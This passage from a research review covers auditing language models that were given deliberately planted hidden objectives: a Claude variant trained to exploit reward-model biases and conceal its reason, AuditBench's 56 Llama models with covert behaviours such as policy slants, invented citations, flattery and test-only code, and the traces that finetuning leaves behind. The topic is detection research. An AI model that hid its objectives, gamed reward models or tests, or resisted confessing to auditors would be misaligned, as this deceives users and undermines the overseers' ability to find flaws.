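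For groups of connections, the index was 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline that took the scores into account. Repeating the extraction on one model gave an index of 0.78 to 0.80, but in the sparse model this was only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 for random circuits of the same size. The two models may use different mechanisms, so low overlap between them doesn't prove that the method failed. The high overlap between heads mostly came from how the heads were numbered.

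Knowing the task's structure was more useful for a causal test. Some parts appeared in the circuit for a complex proof but not in the circuits for the simple proofs it combined. If the circuits are right, removing those parts should lower accuracy on complex proofs but not on simple ones. In the sparse model, removing them lowered accuracy on complex proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simple proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. The prediction held, although the effect was small for at least one task.

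### The search for a hidden objective

The experiments so far test whether a method can recover a feature or an algorithm. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues set a task closer to a real investigation. They planted an objective in a model and asked teams of people to find it.

The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Chatbot developers often train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the planted objective as doing whatever reward models score highly, even when this is bad for the user. The model first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a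 doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide its reason for doing so.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same people also cannot repeat the test once they know the answer, so later studies have mostly used AI agents instead.

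In one of these, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the same model with different combinations of tools. To succeed, the agent had to find the root cause, which was that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models. Agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) could do this even without the model's training data. A typical agent would ask for a recipe, notice chocolate in it, and find NLA descriptions of the chocolate as a known reward-model bias.

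SAEs gave no reliable improvement. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects the chocolate with the missing medical advice. An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found that agents succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, and failed with one trained on text that didn't. The successful SAE may therefore have helped largely by letting agents search for incriminating documents.

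The result is valuable for NLAs because it concerns a claim about a model's motives, a kind of claim that nobody can normally check. But although the NLA helped agents explain the odd behaviours, it didn't help them find significantly more. When agents could search only the first part of the training data, which contained the invented documents, they did well without an NLA, and having one gave no benefit.

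The researchers also had evidence about which layer to choose, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. They trained the NLA and the SAE on a layer where earlier work on the same model had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Testing a tool on one model can't show how well it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One version quietly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third gives only positive feedback when the user is an Anthropic researcher.

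They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder method used example answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

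| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the agent has begun, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

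The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that do look inside raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, those trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession. On the models given the stronger training, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points.

SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they helped in some cases. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs using conversation alone and in eight with an SAE. Features about regulation and criticism of government led the agent to question the model about AI policy until it revealed the bias. This is a good way to use an uncertain explanation, since the agent treated the features as a hint and tested it on the model's behaviour. Two of the tools that don't look inside the model did better, with 15 successes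 each.

A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the investigator. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed features for competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It affects any benchmark that judges an explanation by an investigator's success, because a failure may be due to the investigator rather than the explanation.

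The success rates also leave out false alarms. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an agent would report one in a normal model, and the agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. The honesty tool's poor results suggest that false alarms matter, because models under its influence often confessed to faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time following up the confessions. Including some models with nothing planted would make it possible to measure the false alarm rate, much as random networks do for heat maps and probes.

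### Are planted traits too easy to find?

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted trait may be easier to find than a flaw that arises in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that had been fine-tuned, or given extra training, on a narrow subject. They ran each model before and after fine-tuning on ordinary web text unrelated to that subject, and averaged the difference in its activations on the first few tokens.

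When the researchers added these differences to a model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text like its fine-tuning data. For example, a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes began to write about a method for baking them when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the fine-tuning data as agents that could only talk to the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

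A tool could therefore pass a test on a planted trait by detecting this residue and nothing about how the trait works. This may partly explain the NLA's success. It sometimes named the fictional Oxford study even when the prompt was a general question such as "What is your hidden goal?"

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, which happens when every training example shares the same theme. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed them, though sometimes the model then learned the intended trait less well. The researchers can't rule out that other traces remain.

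Another response is to vary how the traits are planted, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. They found that models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on conversations, which fits the objection. Average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, so a researcher who tested tools only on the easiest group would be far too optimistic about them. But nobody knows which group most resembles a future model with a real flaw.

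If planted traits are easier to find than accidental ones, a tool's failure to find them should count heavily against it. This argument is reasonable for models like the one that learned about cakes, but weaker for the hardest models in AuditBench, which were specially trained to hide their traits. A flaw that arises by accident, like replying in the wrong language, usually isn't hidden by such training, so it may be easier to find than a planted one.

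An accidental flaw can also provide a known right answer if someone later finds its cause. For example, faulty training data that no one had planted as a test caused Claude's Russian replies. Such cases avoid the objection completely, but they are rare, and researchers are more likely to publish investigations in which an explanation led to the cause than those in which it didn't.
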